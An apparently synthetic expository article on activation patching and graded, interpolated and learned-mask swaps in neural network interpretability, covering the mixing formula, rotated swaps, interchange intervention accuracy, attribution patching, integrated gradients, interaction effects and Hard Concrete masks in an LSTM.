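# Weighted, interpolated and learned-mask activation swaps between two runs of a neural network

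## Mixing two runs at one site: the basic operation

In an activation swap, an experimenter runs a trained neural network on one input, overwrites part of its internal state with the state it had on another input, and observes how the output changes. If the output moves towards what the second input would have produced, the overwritten part held something that the output depends on. A graded swap instead replaces each number in that part with a blend of its values from the two runs, using a weight between 0 and 1 to set how much comes from the second input. Researchers use both methods mainly for localisation, which means claiming that a particular part of a network carries a particular piece of information that the output depends on. An optimiser often chooses the weights in graded swaps, and researchers may be tempted to read them as a map of where the information is.

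Most of this work concerns language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a token's position and adds its own result to it, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The numbers inside the network at each step are its activations. Attention, one of the operations inside a layer, also carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the end of a sentence can hold facts about the sentence's subject. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model in which each vector has 4,096 coordinates. A neuron, in the loose sense common in this literature, is any one of these coordinates.

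In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a language model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The experimenter also runs the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and copies the layer 20 vector at the word "Tower" into layer 20 of the Colosseum run. The model now answers "Paris".

The Colosseum sentence is the base, the input whose run the experimenter alters. The Eiffel Tower sentence is the source, the input that supplies the activations. The site is where the swap happens, here one token position in one layer. It could also be a whole layer, a single neuron, or an attention head (one of several units that work side by side within an attention layer). Setting the site to exactly its value in the source run is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Lincroft and colleagues call the base the target, and Heimersheim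 and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it the destination.

A swap can only reveal parts of the network that treat the two inputs differently. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping between them will find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but will miss those that register "this is a political leader" or "the answer is a country", however much the answer relies on them, because they do the same thing in both runs. The same limit applies to learned weights, as the mathematics below shows.

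### The formula and its three forms

Write b for the vector at the site on the base and s for the vector there on the source. A graded swap sets the site to

h = (1 − m) × b + m × s

where the multiplication goes coordinate by coordinate. A weight of 0 leaves a coordinate at its base value and a weight of 1 gives it its source value.

The simplest version uses a single mixing coefficient α for every coordinate at the site. As α goes from 0 to 1, the state moves in a straight line from b to s.

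A mask gives each unit its own weight, and a unit may be a neuron or something much larger. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) trains weights for whole blocks of a layer, attention heads and neurons together. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts most of its weights on the connections between components, so one later component can receive the base version of an activation while another receives the source version. Both papers write the formula the other way round, so that a weight of 1 keeps the value from the original input and a weight of 0 brings in the altered one. Anyone comparing weights across papers has to check which convention each one uses.

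The remaining form changes the coordinates before it mixes. A rotation R re-expresses the vector along a new set of perpendicular axes, each of which can combine many neurons. The experimenter mixes along those axes and then rotates back:

h = R⁻¹((1 − m) × Rb + m × Rs)

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation R and completely swaps a fixed number of the rotated coordinates. Wu and colleagues then allowed fractional weights in the rotated space during training, so that the number of swapped coordinates could also be learned. The rotation matters only when different axes get different weights. With a single coefficient α, rotating, mixing and rotating back gives the same blend of b and s as mixing without the rotation.

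### Two neurons and a sum

A site with two neurons can show what a rotation adds. Suppose we want to swap the sum of the two activations, and the rest of the network also uses their difference (first minus second) for something else. A clean swap should replace the base's sum with the source's and leave the base's difference unchanged.

Let the base be b = (1, 0), with sum 1 and difference 1, and let the source be s = (0, 2), with sum 2 and difference −2. The only state with the source's sum and the base's difference is (1.5, 0.5), which is the state we want.

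Mixing b = (1, 0) and s = (0, 2) on axes rotated by 45 degrees can produce (1.5, 0.5). The new axes are the sum, (x + y)/√2, and the difference, (y − x)/√2. On these axes, b is (0.71, −0.71) and s is (1.41, 1.41). A weight of 1 on the sum axis takes that coordinate from s, and a weight of 0 on the difference axis keeps that coordinate from b, so the mixture is (1.41, −0.71). Rotating back to the original axes gives (1.5, 0.5).

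A mask over the two neurons cannot produce these values. The second neuron would need a weight of 0.25, which is allowed, but the first would need (1 − m) × 1 + m × 0 = 1.5, so m = −0.5. Weights between 0 and 1 keep each neuron between its base value and its source value, and 1.5 lies outside the first neuron's range of 0 to 1. A neuron mask can therefore fail on a site that holds the right information because the information lies along a direction that combines the neurons, so a poor mask score is weak evidence that the information is absent.

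The rotated swap set the first neuron to 1.5, a value it took in neither run. The experimenter wanted that here, but rotated swaps in general can produce such values, and a learned rotation can do so in ways the experimenter did not intend.

### How training sets a weight

To learn a mask, the experimenter picks a loss L, a number that is small when the network gives the desired output after the swap, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The network itself stays fixed. The weight on coordinate i affects the output only through

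h_i = (1 − m_i) × b_i + m_i × s_i

and a small increase in m_i moves h_i at the rate s_i − b_i. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂m_i = (∂L/∂h_i) × (s_i − b_i)

The first factor measures how strongly the loss responds to that coordinate at the current mixed state. The second measures how far apart the two runs are on it. If base and source agree on a coordinate, the second factor is zero, so the loss gives the weight no gradient, whatever the coordinate does in the network. The weight then stays at its initial value unless a penalty on the size of the mask changes it. In the Merkel and Biden example, a neuron that encoded "the answer is a country" in both runs could be indispensable and still finish with a weight of 0, so its weight doesn't measure its importance. With many training pairs the gradients average, so the effect of the loss on a weight depends on whether the coordinate differs within any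 pair and whether those differences push the weight in the same direction.

A weight can also get no gradient because the first factor is zero. For example, the next layer might pass on only the amount by which a coordinate exceeds 1, and the coordinate might be 0 on the base and 2 on the source. A full swap then has an effect, but a small change near the base does not, so the loss is flat for an optimiser that starts with the weight near 0.

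Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, has this problem. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, describe it with a function F(t), in which each component moves a fraction t_i of the way from its value on the original prompt to its value on the contrasting one. The slope of F with respect to t_i at t = 0 is the component's attribution-patching score, and the change in F when t_i goes from 0 to 1 is its exact effect. The two can differ greatly. In an illustration on the language model GPT-2, they found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Mask training is less affected because it recomputes the slope as the weights change, but each step still relies on a local slope.

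The gradient for a rotated swap has the same form. For weight k, it is the k-th rotated coordinate of the output gradient times the k-th rotated coordinate of s − b. But because R is also learned, the optimiser can choose axes that lie partly along the output gradient and partly along s − b. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example. The source differs from the base by 1 on the first coordinate and not at all on the second, and the output rises equally with both. Swapping the whole state raises the output by 1, while swapping only along the axis at 22.5 degrees to the first coordinate raises it by 1.207. The extra comes from the second coordinate, which the partial swap moves by 0.354 even though it has the same value in both runs. A neuron mask could not have changed that coordinate. A rotated swap can therefore have a larger effect than the full swap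 without isolating the information any better.

### Why the weights are continuous, and why they end up as 0 or 1

Most masks are meant to show whether each unit belongs to the set that carries the information. With n units there are 2ⁿ possible sets, which for a vector the size of Alpaca's is more than 10¹²⁰⁰, too many to try. Gradient descent can't be applied directly either, because a weight that can only be 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, faced both problems when pruning a network's own parameters, and much of the later work on masks uses their solution. All these methods let the weights take values between 0 and 1 during training, but they do so in different ways. Hard Concrete gates, clamped weights and an annealed boundary are each described later with the experiments that used them.

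After training, the experimenter usually binarises the mask by rounding every weight to 0 or 1 before measuring anything. Bhaskar and colleagues apply a threshold, such as 0.5. Wu and colleagues round their rotated mask to 0s and 1s for evaluation. Haider and colleagues also round, then switch off every neuron inside a block whose weight rounded to 0.

The two-neuron example shows why this step matters. Suppose the output depends only on the sum, so the loss does not constrain the difference. The neuron mask (0, 0.5) gives the state (1, 1), whose sum of 2 matches the source's exactly, so the soft mask scores perfectly. Rounding the mask changes the state to (1, 0) or (1, 2), with sum 1 or 3, and both are wrong. The soft mask had matched the total by scaling one neuron, without finding a set of neurons that holds the sum. A large drop in accuracy after binarising is a sign of this kind of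 scaling.

### Three meanings of 0.5

Graded swaps produce intermediate weights for different reasons, and the number alone does not tell them apart.

A weight of 0.5 may be a half-strength intervention. The experimenter sets α to 0.5, runs the network on the state halfway between b and s, and takes the output as the result. Nothing has been optimised, so the weight is a setting of the experiment rather than a finding about the network.

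An intermediate weight may instead come from an optimiser that has not settled. Training may have stopped early, some pairs may push the weight up while others push it down, or the coordinate may never differ between base and source, so its weight may still be at its starting value. None of these cases is evidence that the neuron holds half of the information.

The value may also be a probability. In the basic version of Louizos and colleagues' method, each unit has a gate that is either open or shut, and training adjusts the probability that it is open. The average loss over many random draws changes smoothly with these probabilities, which gives training a slope to follow that a yes-or-no choice lacks. A value of 0.5 means that the unit is in the set on half of the draws. When Louizos and colleagues smooth the gate to make it trainable, they choose a function that makes it behave more like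 "a binary gate (rather than a scale variable)".

In a nonlinear network, using the weight as a swap strength and using it as a swap probability can give different answers. Suppose the second neuron in the earlier example has weight 0.5, and the network answers "yes" only when the sum is between 1.5 and 2.5. A half-strength swap always gives a sum of 2, so the answer is always "yes". Swapping with probability 0.5 gives a sum of either 1 or 3, so the answer is never "yes".

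### Scoring a swap

To judge whether a swap worked, the experimenter needs a hypothesis that predicts the correct output. The hypothesis is a small algorithm that solves the same task, and its named intermediate quantities are called causal variables. For a given base and source, the experimenter works out what the algorithm would answer on the base if one variable had its source value, then checks whether the network gives that answer after the corresponding swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which it does.

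Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. A network with two neurons computes "p and q". With true as 1 and false as 0, the neurons' activations are 0.94p − 0.34q and 0.34p + 0.94q. The network outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both true. The hypothesis is that the first neuron holds p. Suppose p is false and q is true in the base, and both are true in the source. Replacing the base's p with the source's makes the algorithm output "true". Replacing the base's first activation with the source's gives a sum of only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails on this pair. Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that are exactly p and q, and swapping the first coordinate makes the network match the algorithm for every pair of inputs.

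The wrong hypothesis still scores high. The neuron swap gives the predicted answer for fifteen of the sixteen possible pairs of base and source, an IIA of 94%. Making no swap would score twelve out of sixteen, because in those twelve pairs the source's p does not change the answer. An IIA therefore means little without a baseline from an uninformative swap on the same pairs, which Wu and colleagues get by replacing the learned rotation with a random one.

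IIA is also coarse because it measures only whether the output changed to the predicted answer, not how far it moved. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that when a full swap already produces the right answer, IIA cannot show whether a learned swap moves the output further.

A rotation of Alpaca's 4,096-number vectors has 16.8 million adjustable entries, enough to fit chance patterns in the training pairs, so careful experiments use three separate sets of pairs. The optimiser fits the weights and the rotation on the training pairs. The experimenter uses a second set, the tuning or validation pairs, to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty or the layer. The reported score comes from a third, held-out set used for neither purpose. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier work on finding circuits (subnetworks responsible for one behaviour) evaluated its methods on the same examples it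 had used for the search. On one of their tasks, they instead trained on 200 examples, tuned on another 200 and tested on 36,084.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, keeps one test set private. Entrants upload their circuits or rotations, and the organisers run the test. For one task, the private set also contains names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data, so methods are tested on new material as well as new pairs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a competition built on the benchmark, lists 10,000 training examples for one task but only 110 for another. The smaller task has 50 examples in its tuning set and in each of its two test sets, so the result of a single swap can change a score by two percentage points.

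### States that no input produces

Mueller and colleagues report that researchers often argue for full swaps over cruder methods, such as setting activations to zero, because a full swap only gives a component values that it takes on some input. A mixture doesn't guarantee this. The midpoint between the "Rome" state and the "Paris" state may be a state that the network reaches on some other sentence, but if the states for different cities form separate clusters, the midpoint can fall between them, at a state that no input produces.

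Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that even a mask of only 0s and 1s can produce a state outside the set of natural states. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin, and two inputs give the states (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. They show that the same thing happens for nearly every shape the set of natural states could have, except a box with its sides parallel to the neuron axes. Mixing the two states with a single coefficient would have stayed inside the disc, because a straight line between two points of a disc never leaves it, but the same mix could leave a ring.

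They also measured the effect in practice for several methods, including the rotated swaps of Wu and colleagues. For every method, the altered states were further from the natural states than natural states are from each other. Whether this undermines a result depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it makes no difference to what later layers compute. They call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, because the network can then produce the predicted answer through a computation it doesn't normally use.

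## One mixing coefficient: what happens halfway between two prompts

A single coefficient α can set the mix of the two runs' activations across the whole site. At α = 0 the base run is unaltered, and at α = 1 the swap is complete. In trained language models, the output often stays close to its starting value as α rises, changes quickly over a short stretch, and then barely changes again, so half a swap need not have half the effect.

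### The curve from one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured this response in five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the open Qwen2 and OLMo families. They ran each model on one prompt while mixing in the residual stream from another, at the last token after the first layer, using 50 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1. For each α, they measured how far the last layer's output vector at that token was from its value in the unaltered run. The model computes its next-token prediction from this vector. They divided each distance by the distance at α = 1, so every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1. A proportional response then gives a straight line with slope 1, while a threshold gives a much steeper stretch between two flat ones.

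The first experiment used six pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token. In these models a token cannot influence earlier positions, so a full swap at this site reproduces the second prompt's run exactly. The site therefore contains everything that separates the two prompts, so the pairs are a good test of what a partial swap reveals.

Three of the pairs were dissimilar. For example, Qwen2-0.5B predicts "quiet" after "The house at the end of the street was very", but "a" when the last word is "in" instead of "very". For these pairs, the curve had two flat stretches with a sharp jump between them. The gap between the scores of the two predicted words had much the same shape, so the jump is a change in what the model predicts, not an artifact of the distance measure. The other three pairs were similar, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", and gave nearly straight curves.

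Janiak and colleagues concluded that the space of activations divides into stable regions. Small changes to an activation barely affect the output inside a region but strongly affect it at a boundary. On this reading, similar prompts share a region, while dissimilar prompts fall in different ones. The rescaling removes information about how far the output moved in total, so a straight curve for "mist" and "dust" can represent a small change. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suspect that more capable models make distinct predictions even for prompts close in meaning.

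Hundreds or thousands of gating units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between the two ends of a path, but the output seemed to cross only one boundary. The regions are therefore not simply the areas where a fixed set of these units stays on.

To test the pattern more widely, they drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The earlier tokens in these pairs also differ, so α = 1 brings in only the last position of the second passage. In both model families, the steepest part of the curve was steeper in larger models. OLMo models with random, untrained parameters gave nearly straight curves, and the jump became sharper during training. This sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one.

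A typical curve can sharpen because more pairs of prompts lie on opposite sides of a boundary or because the boundaries become narrower. To distinguish these causes, Janiak and colleagues coloured flat slices through the activation space by how closely the output at each point resembled the outputs of three real prompts. The colours blended smoothly before training. Later they formed solid blocks with increasingly sharp borders, and some blocks appeared to split, so both causes seem to contribute.

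Mixing after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1 gave smoother curves that still jumped near the middle. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models. Gemma was an exception, which they did not explain.

### Where the flat stretches form

Experiments in 2025 on GPT-2 Large, an older 36-layer model, found that these flat stretches, also called activation plateaus, build up gradually. Each layer after the mixing point flattens the ends of the curve a little more and sharpens the jump between them. The effect depends most on the number of layers between the mixing point and the measurement, although early layers sharpen the jump somewhat more than late ones.

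A layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, which is a small network of neurons that processes each position separately. When the experimenters held every attention block's output at its average over the whole path, so that only the MLP blocks could respond to α, the plateaus remained almost unchanged. When they held the MLP outputs fixed instead, the plateaus vanished. The MLP blocks were also most sensitive to small changes in their input at the values of α where the output jumped.

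Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm, the step that rescales the vector before each block. That version began as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, and its LayerNorm was removed during further training, so other parts of the network may have taken over one of LayerNorm's functions.

These experiments used spherical interpolation instead of a straight line. A straight line between two vectors that point in different directions passes closer to the origin than either end. For two perpendicular vectors of length 1, the midpoint has length 0.71, so a strange response there might come from the vector being unusually short. Spherical interpolation changes both direction and length steadily from one end to the other. It is not quite a graded swap as defined earlier, because halfway between the two perpendicular vectors each has a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.5. Janiak and colleagues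 had used straight lines, arguing that most of them stay close to the sphere near which real activations lie. Plateaus appear on both kinds of path, so the shortening is unlikely to be their main cause.

The function of the plateaus is less clear. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) interprets them as a sign that the network corrects small errors in its own activations, and finds that the network responds differently to directions thought to carry features than to baseline directions. The paper notes that the plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to return states to the curved surface on which ordinary activations lie. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations sit in separate basins with barriers between them, while synthetic activations mostly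 share a single basin. On any of these accounts, the network tends to suppress small steps away from a natural state, including a graded swap with a small α.

### A half-strength swap that shows nothing

This is a problem for localisation. In the "very" and "in" example, the site certainly holds the difference between the prompts, but a swap with a small α barely changes the output. An experimenter who tried only small values would wrongly conclude that the site doesn't matter. At α = 0.5, the result depends on which side of the boundary the midpoint falls on. A null result at that value is weak evidence against a site unless the full swap also does nothing. A large effect at α = 0.5 doesn't mean that a site holds more information than another, because the boundary may just be closer to the base.

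Attribution patching uses only the slope at α = 0 to estimate the effect of patching. Two forward runs and one backward pass give estimates for every site, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, the estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and poor for whole residual-stream vectors and the first MLP block. Nanda's explanation is that a linear approximation works best for small changes, and replacing the whole vector is a large change. Such a replacement is also the kind of change most likely to move the state across a boundary.

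A numerical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that the probability of the source's answer is

p(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(α − 0.7)))

This curve starts nearly flat, rises around α = 0.7, and then flattens again. A larger k makes the rise steeper. The table compares the true effect of a full swap with what other measurements would give.

| Measurement | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full swap, p(1) − p(0) | 0.998 | 1.000 |
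| Half-strength swap, p(0.5) − p(0) | 0.018 | 0.000000002 |
| Slope at α = 0 | 0.000017 | 4 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Average of 5 slopes (α = 0, 0.2, …, 0.8) | 0.850 | 0.0018 |
| Average of 50 slopes (α = 0, 0.02, …, 0.98) | 0.997 | 1.002 |

With k = 20, the full swap makes the source's answer almost certain, while the half-strength swap raises its probability by less than two percentage points. Extrapolating linearly from the slope at zero underestimates the full swap's effect by a factor of about 60,000.

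Experimenters often score a swap by the KL divergence between the network's original predictions and its predictions after the swap, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. At α = 0 they agree, so the divergence is at its minimum and its slope is zero at every site, regardless of how much the full swap changes the predictions.

The slope can also give false positives. GPT-2 Small has backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when another head stops working. Nanda notes that their adjustments can have large effects partway through a swap but cancel out over the full swap, so the slope may flag a head whose full swap changes little. Nanda considers this an advantage in a first search, because false positives are easier to check than missed components.

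### Averaging the slope along the path

Calculus offers a remedy. Let F(α) be the output score when the site is at b + α(s − b). Provided the network is smooth along the path, the effect of a full swap is exactly

F(1) − F(0) = ∫₀¹ F′(α) dα

where F′(α) is the gradient at the mixed state multiplied by s − b. In other words, the full effect is the average slope over the path. If the output changes anywhere between base and source, some part of the path has a nonzero slope, and a fine enough average will pick it up. This technique, called integrated gradients, began as a way to score how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction.

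*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applied integrated gradients to the search for circuits. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between components, so testing each one with its own swap is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead scores each connection by the slope at the unaltered run. The paper's variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over five points between the two inputs.

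In the table, five slopes recover most of the effect when k = 20. When k = 100 they miss almost all of it, because the points at 0.6 and 0.8 both lie on flat stretches. Path averaging works only if the steps are fine enough that a point falls on the jump. Hanna and colleagues chose five steps for GPT-2 Small, but five may not be enough for larger models, where Janiak and colleagues found sharper jumps.

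EAP-IG also differs from the formula above by mixing the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. It measures the slope at every connection as the network processes the mixture, so each step needs only one pass for all the connections. But every component changes at once, and each follows the path that the mixed input produces instead of a straight line from b to s, so the exact equality between the average slope and the full swap no longer holds for a single connection.

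Another variant, EAP-IG-activations, follows the formula more closely by mixing the activations at each layer separately, which takes more compute as the network gets deeper. Mueller and colleagues compared it with blending the inputs on eleven combinations of model and task, scoring how much of the model's performance the resulting circuits recovered. Blending the inputs scored higher on nine, tied on one and scored lower on one.

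Hanna and colleagues tested each circuit's faithfulness by giving every connection outside the circuit its value from the other prompt and checking whether the model still behaved as before. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits chosen by real swaps were sometimes better than both. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still describes the flat-slope problem as a known failure of EAP.

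### When the effect depends on the rest of the network

The effect of swapping one component also depends on the state of the rest of the network. Suppose the output is x × y, where x comes from the component under study and y from the rest of the network. Both are 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Putting the second prompt's x into the first run lowers the output from 1 to 0. The reverse swap changes nothing, because y is 0 in the second run. Whether the component appears to matter therefore depends on which run receives the swap, even though both swaps use the same two values of x.

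Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between these two effects the interaction. They prove that it obeys

|interaction| ≤ ‖Δc‖ × ‖Δr‖ × K

where ‖Δc‖ is the distance between the component's two activations, ‖Δr‖ is the distance between the two states of whatever bypasses the component, and K is the greatest curvature of the output over the states in question. If the later layers are affine there, meaning that they compute a constant plus a linear function, K is zero and the interaction vanishes at any distance.

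They also moved six attention heads of GPT-2 Small gradually from one activation to the other. The task was indirect object identification. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, the model should name Mary as the recipient. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. But these are averages over prompts. Individual prompts may still have thresholds, because jumps at different values of α can average out to a nearly straight line.

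A graded swap multiplies ‖Δc‖ by α, so a small α keeps the interaction small in absolute terms, but the measurement is no purer because the component's own effect shrinks too. In the x × y example, moving x a fraction α of the way changes the first run's output by α and leaves the second run's unchanged, so the interaction makes up the whole effect however small α is. The slope at α = 0 has the same limitation, since it describes how the component acts in the base run and may be quite different in the other run. At large α, the interaction can be larger, and the path is more likely to cross a boundary, where curvature is high.

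The effect can be large in real models. In GPT-2 Small, head 9 of layer 9 helps copy the correct name into the answer. Swapping its activation from the intact prompt into a run on a prompt with different names raises the correct name's score relative to the wrong one by 2.575. The reverse swap lowers that relative score in the intact run by only 0.294. Head 5 of layer 5, which helps detect that a name has occurred twice, shows the opposite pattern, with effects of 0.020 and 1.082 respectively. An experimenter who swaps in only one direction would miss or badly underrate one of these heads.

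Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by their effects in each direction. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.509 on indirect object identification with unrelated names, and 0.15 on the same task in GPT-2 Medium.

Close pairs of prompts reduce the interaction, but they can also make important components easy to miss. When the second prompt only swaps Mary and John, a name still occurs twice, and the heads that detect repetition drop out of the top of the ranking. Tests on artificial models can also miss the interaction. Of 129 small programs that researchers had compiled into transformers for testing interpretability methods, 99 showed essentially none.

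### Dose-response scans

A dose-response scan varies the strength of an intervention over a fixed set of values and records how the output follows. Xizhe Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, ran such scans on up to eight attention heads at a time. Each head's activation was set to

h = b + γβ(s − b)

where γ is the dose, common to all the heads, and β is a strength that Zhang fitted separately for each head. (Zhang calls the input whose run is altered the source; here it remains the base.) The mixing coefficient at a head is therefore γβ, and a dose of 1 is a full swap only if β happens to be 1. The ten doses ran from −1 to 2, so some scans also pushed activations beyond the source or in the opposite direction.

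One set of scans used Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions. The source was the original question, and the base was the same question with its correct option moved to another letter. Zhang counted a scan as orderly if the rank correlation between dose and progress towards the source's output was at least 0.95. Across eight random splits of the data and three ways of choosing the heads, 10 of 24 scans were orderly on humanities questions and 15 of 24 on science and technology questions.

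Zhang also tried replacing s − b with its average over the training pairs. This adds the same vector to every question, so the result is no longer a mixture of two runs. For each way of choosing heads, the output on science and technology questions then rose with the dose in four of the eight splits and fell in the other four.

In the scans on refusals, Zhang moved heads in Qwen3-1.7B from their state on a harmless instruction towards their state on a harmful one and measured the model's preference for opening words typical of a refusal. All 48 scans, half of them with averaged vectors, had a rank correlation of exactly 1. But at a dose of 1, the interventions left, on average, 77% to 93% of the distance to the target output uncovered. On the multiple-choice questions, where fewer scans were orderly, two of the three ways of choosing heads left less than 20% when they used each pair's own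 activations.

The output can therefore move consistently in one direction as the mixing coefficient increases, even if the heads being mixed carry only a small part of what distinguishes the two inputs. A rank correlation also doesn't show the shape of the curve. It is 1 both for a rising straight line and for an output that rises slowly, jumps, and then rises slowly again.

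## Masks over single neurons: number agreement and gender in an LSTM

A single mixing coefficient moves every neuron at a site together, so it can't show which neurons matter. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) gave each neuron its own weight and learned the weights through training. They studied an LSTM, a type of language model that was common before transformers. It processes a sentence one word at a time, carrying its state forward. This one has two layers of 650 neurons, or units, for a total of 1,300.

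One task was number agreement. In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb has to match "boy", although "cars" is closer. The other task was gender bias, measured by whether the model prefers "he" or "she" after a phrase that names an occupation and ends in "because".

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, had already searched the same network for units that track number by setting each unit to zero in turn, and two stood out. When a singular noun stood between a plural subject and its verb, zeroing unit 776 cut accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%. In the reverse case, zeroing unit 988 cut it from 87.2% to 54.2%. Accuracy on easy sentences stayed high whichever single unit was zeroed. Lakretz and colleagues also found other units that store the number of the most recent noun.

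De Cao and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this approach. Testing units one at a time misses sets that work together, and testing every set is impractical because there are about 118 billion ways to choose just four of the 1,300 units. Setting a unit to zero also may not switch off its function.

### A learned vector instead of a source

Their intervention looks like a graded swap:

h = (1 − m) × b + m × v

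Here b is the state on the base, as before, and m is the mask. The vector v is learned along with the mask, not taken from a second run. Each direction of change, such as singular to plural, has its own v, which is the same for every sentence.

This is therefore not an interchange intervention. Success shows that holding a few units at fixed values can change the verb, but not that those units take such values, or even differ, when the network reads a sentence with the other number. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) instead used values from a real source run. They ran GPT-2 on "The nurse said that" while setting a neuron to its value on "The man said that".

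The difference also affects which units can enter the mask. In a source swap, a unit with the same value in both runs gets no gradient from the loss. With a learned vector, v_i − b_i replaces s_i − b_i in the gradient, and training can move v_i away from b_i. A unit that never varies with number can therefore enter the mask if forcing it to an unusual value changes the verb. Many of the learned values are extreme. An LSTM unit's activation lies between −1 and 1, and in one gender experiment every value learned for "he" was 1.00 or −1.00 to two decimals.

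### The objective and the price of a unit

For each sentence, let d be the word that the model prefers and t the alternative. Training minimises the ratio

p(d) / p(t)

For example, Vig and colleagues found that after "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of 7.2. An intervention succeeds if it brings the ratio below 1, making the alternative word (here "he") more likely than the original ("she"), even if the alternative isn't the model's top prediction. The intervention's accuracy is the share of sentences on which it succeeds.

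Overwriting enough units could probably produce any verb, so De Cao and colleagues limited the L0 norm of the mask, which is the number of nonzero weights. This norm counts a weight of 0.5 the same as a weight of 1, so it falls only when a weight becomes exactly zero. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the weights, would also reward lowering a weight from 1 to 0.5, which replaces the unit's activation at half strength.

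With c as the limit on the count, the full problem is

max over λ ≥ 0, min over m and v: Σ p(d)/p(t) + λ × (count − c)

The Lagrange multiplier λ acts as a penalty on each unit the mask uses. Training raises λ while the mask uses more than c units and lowers it once the mask is within that limit. The experimenter sets c and does not have to guess λ.

### Sample, stretch, clip

The count changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope. The Hard Concrete distribution of Louizos and colleagues solves this by making each weight random during training. Each unit has a location a, which training adjusts, and all units share a temperature T. A weight comes about in three steps:

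1. Sample: draw u evenly between 0 and 1 and compute s = sigmoid((log(u/(1 − u)) + a) / T), which lies strictly between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch: compute 1.2s − 0.1, which lies between −0.1 and 1.1.
3. Clip: replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

Three draws with a = 0 and T = 0.5 show the effect:

| u | s | Stretched | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.059 | −0.029 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
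| 0.9 | 0.988 | 1.085 | 1 |

At these settings, 23% of draws give exactly 0, 23% give exactly 1, and the rest fall in between. Without the stretch, no weight would reach 0, so every unit would let a little of v through.

Gradients still reach a because the randomness comes from u, which doesn't depend on a. For a given u, a small change in a moves the weight smoothly unless clipping has fixed it at 0 or 1, so the gradient comes from the draws that land in between. The L0 penalty doesn't need draws, because the probability that a weight is not zero has an exact formula, sigmoid(a + 2.4T), which is smooth everywhere.

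After training, De Cao and colleagues binarised the mask, setting a weight to 1 if its expected value exceeded 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. They also limited how often weights fell strictly between 0 and 1 during training. This discourages solutions that depend on partial weights and break when rounded.

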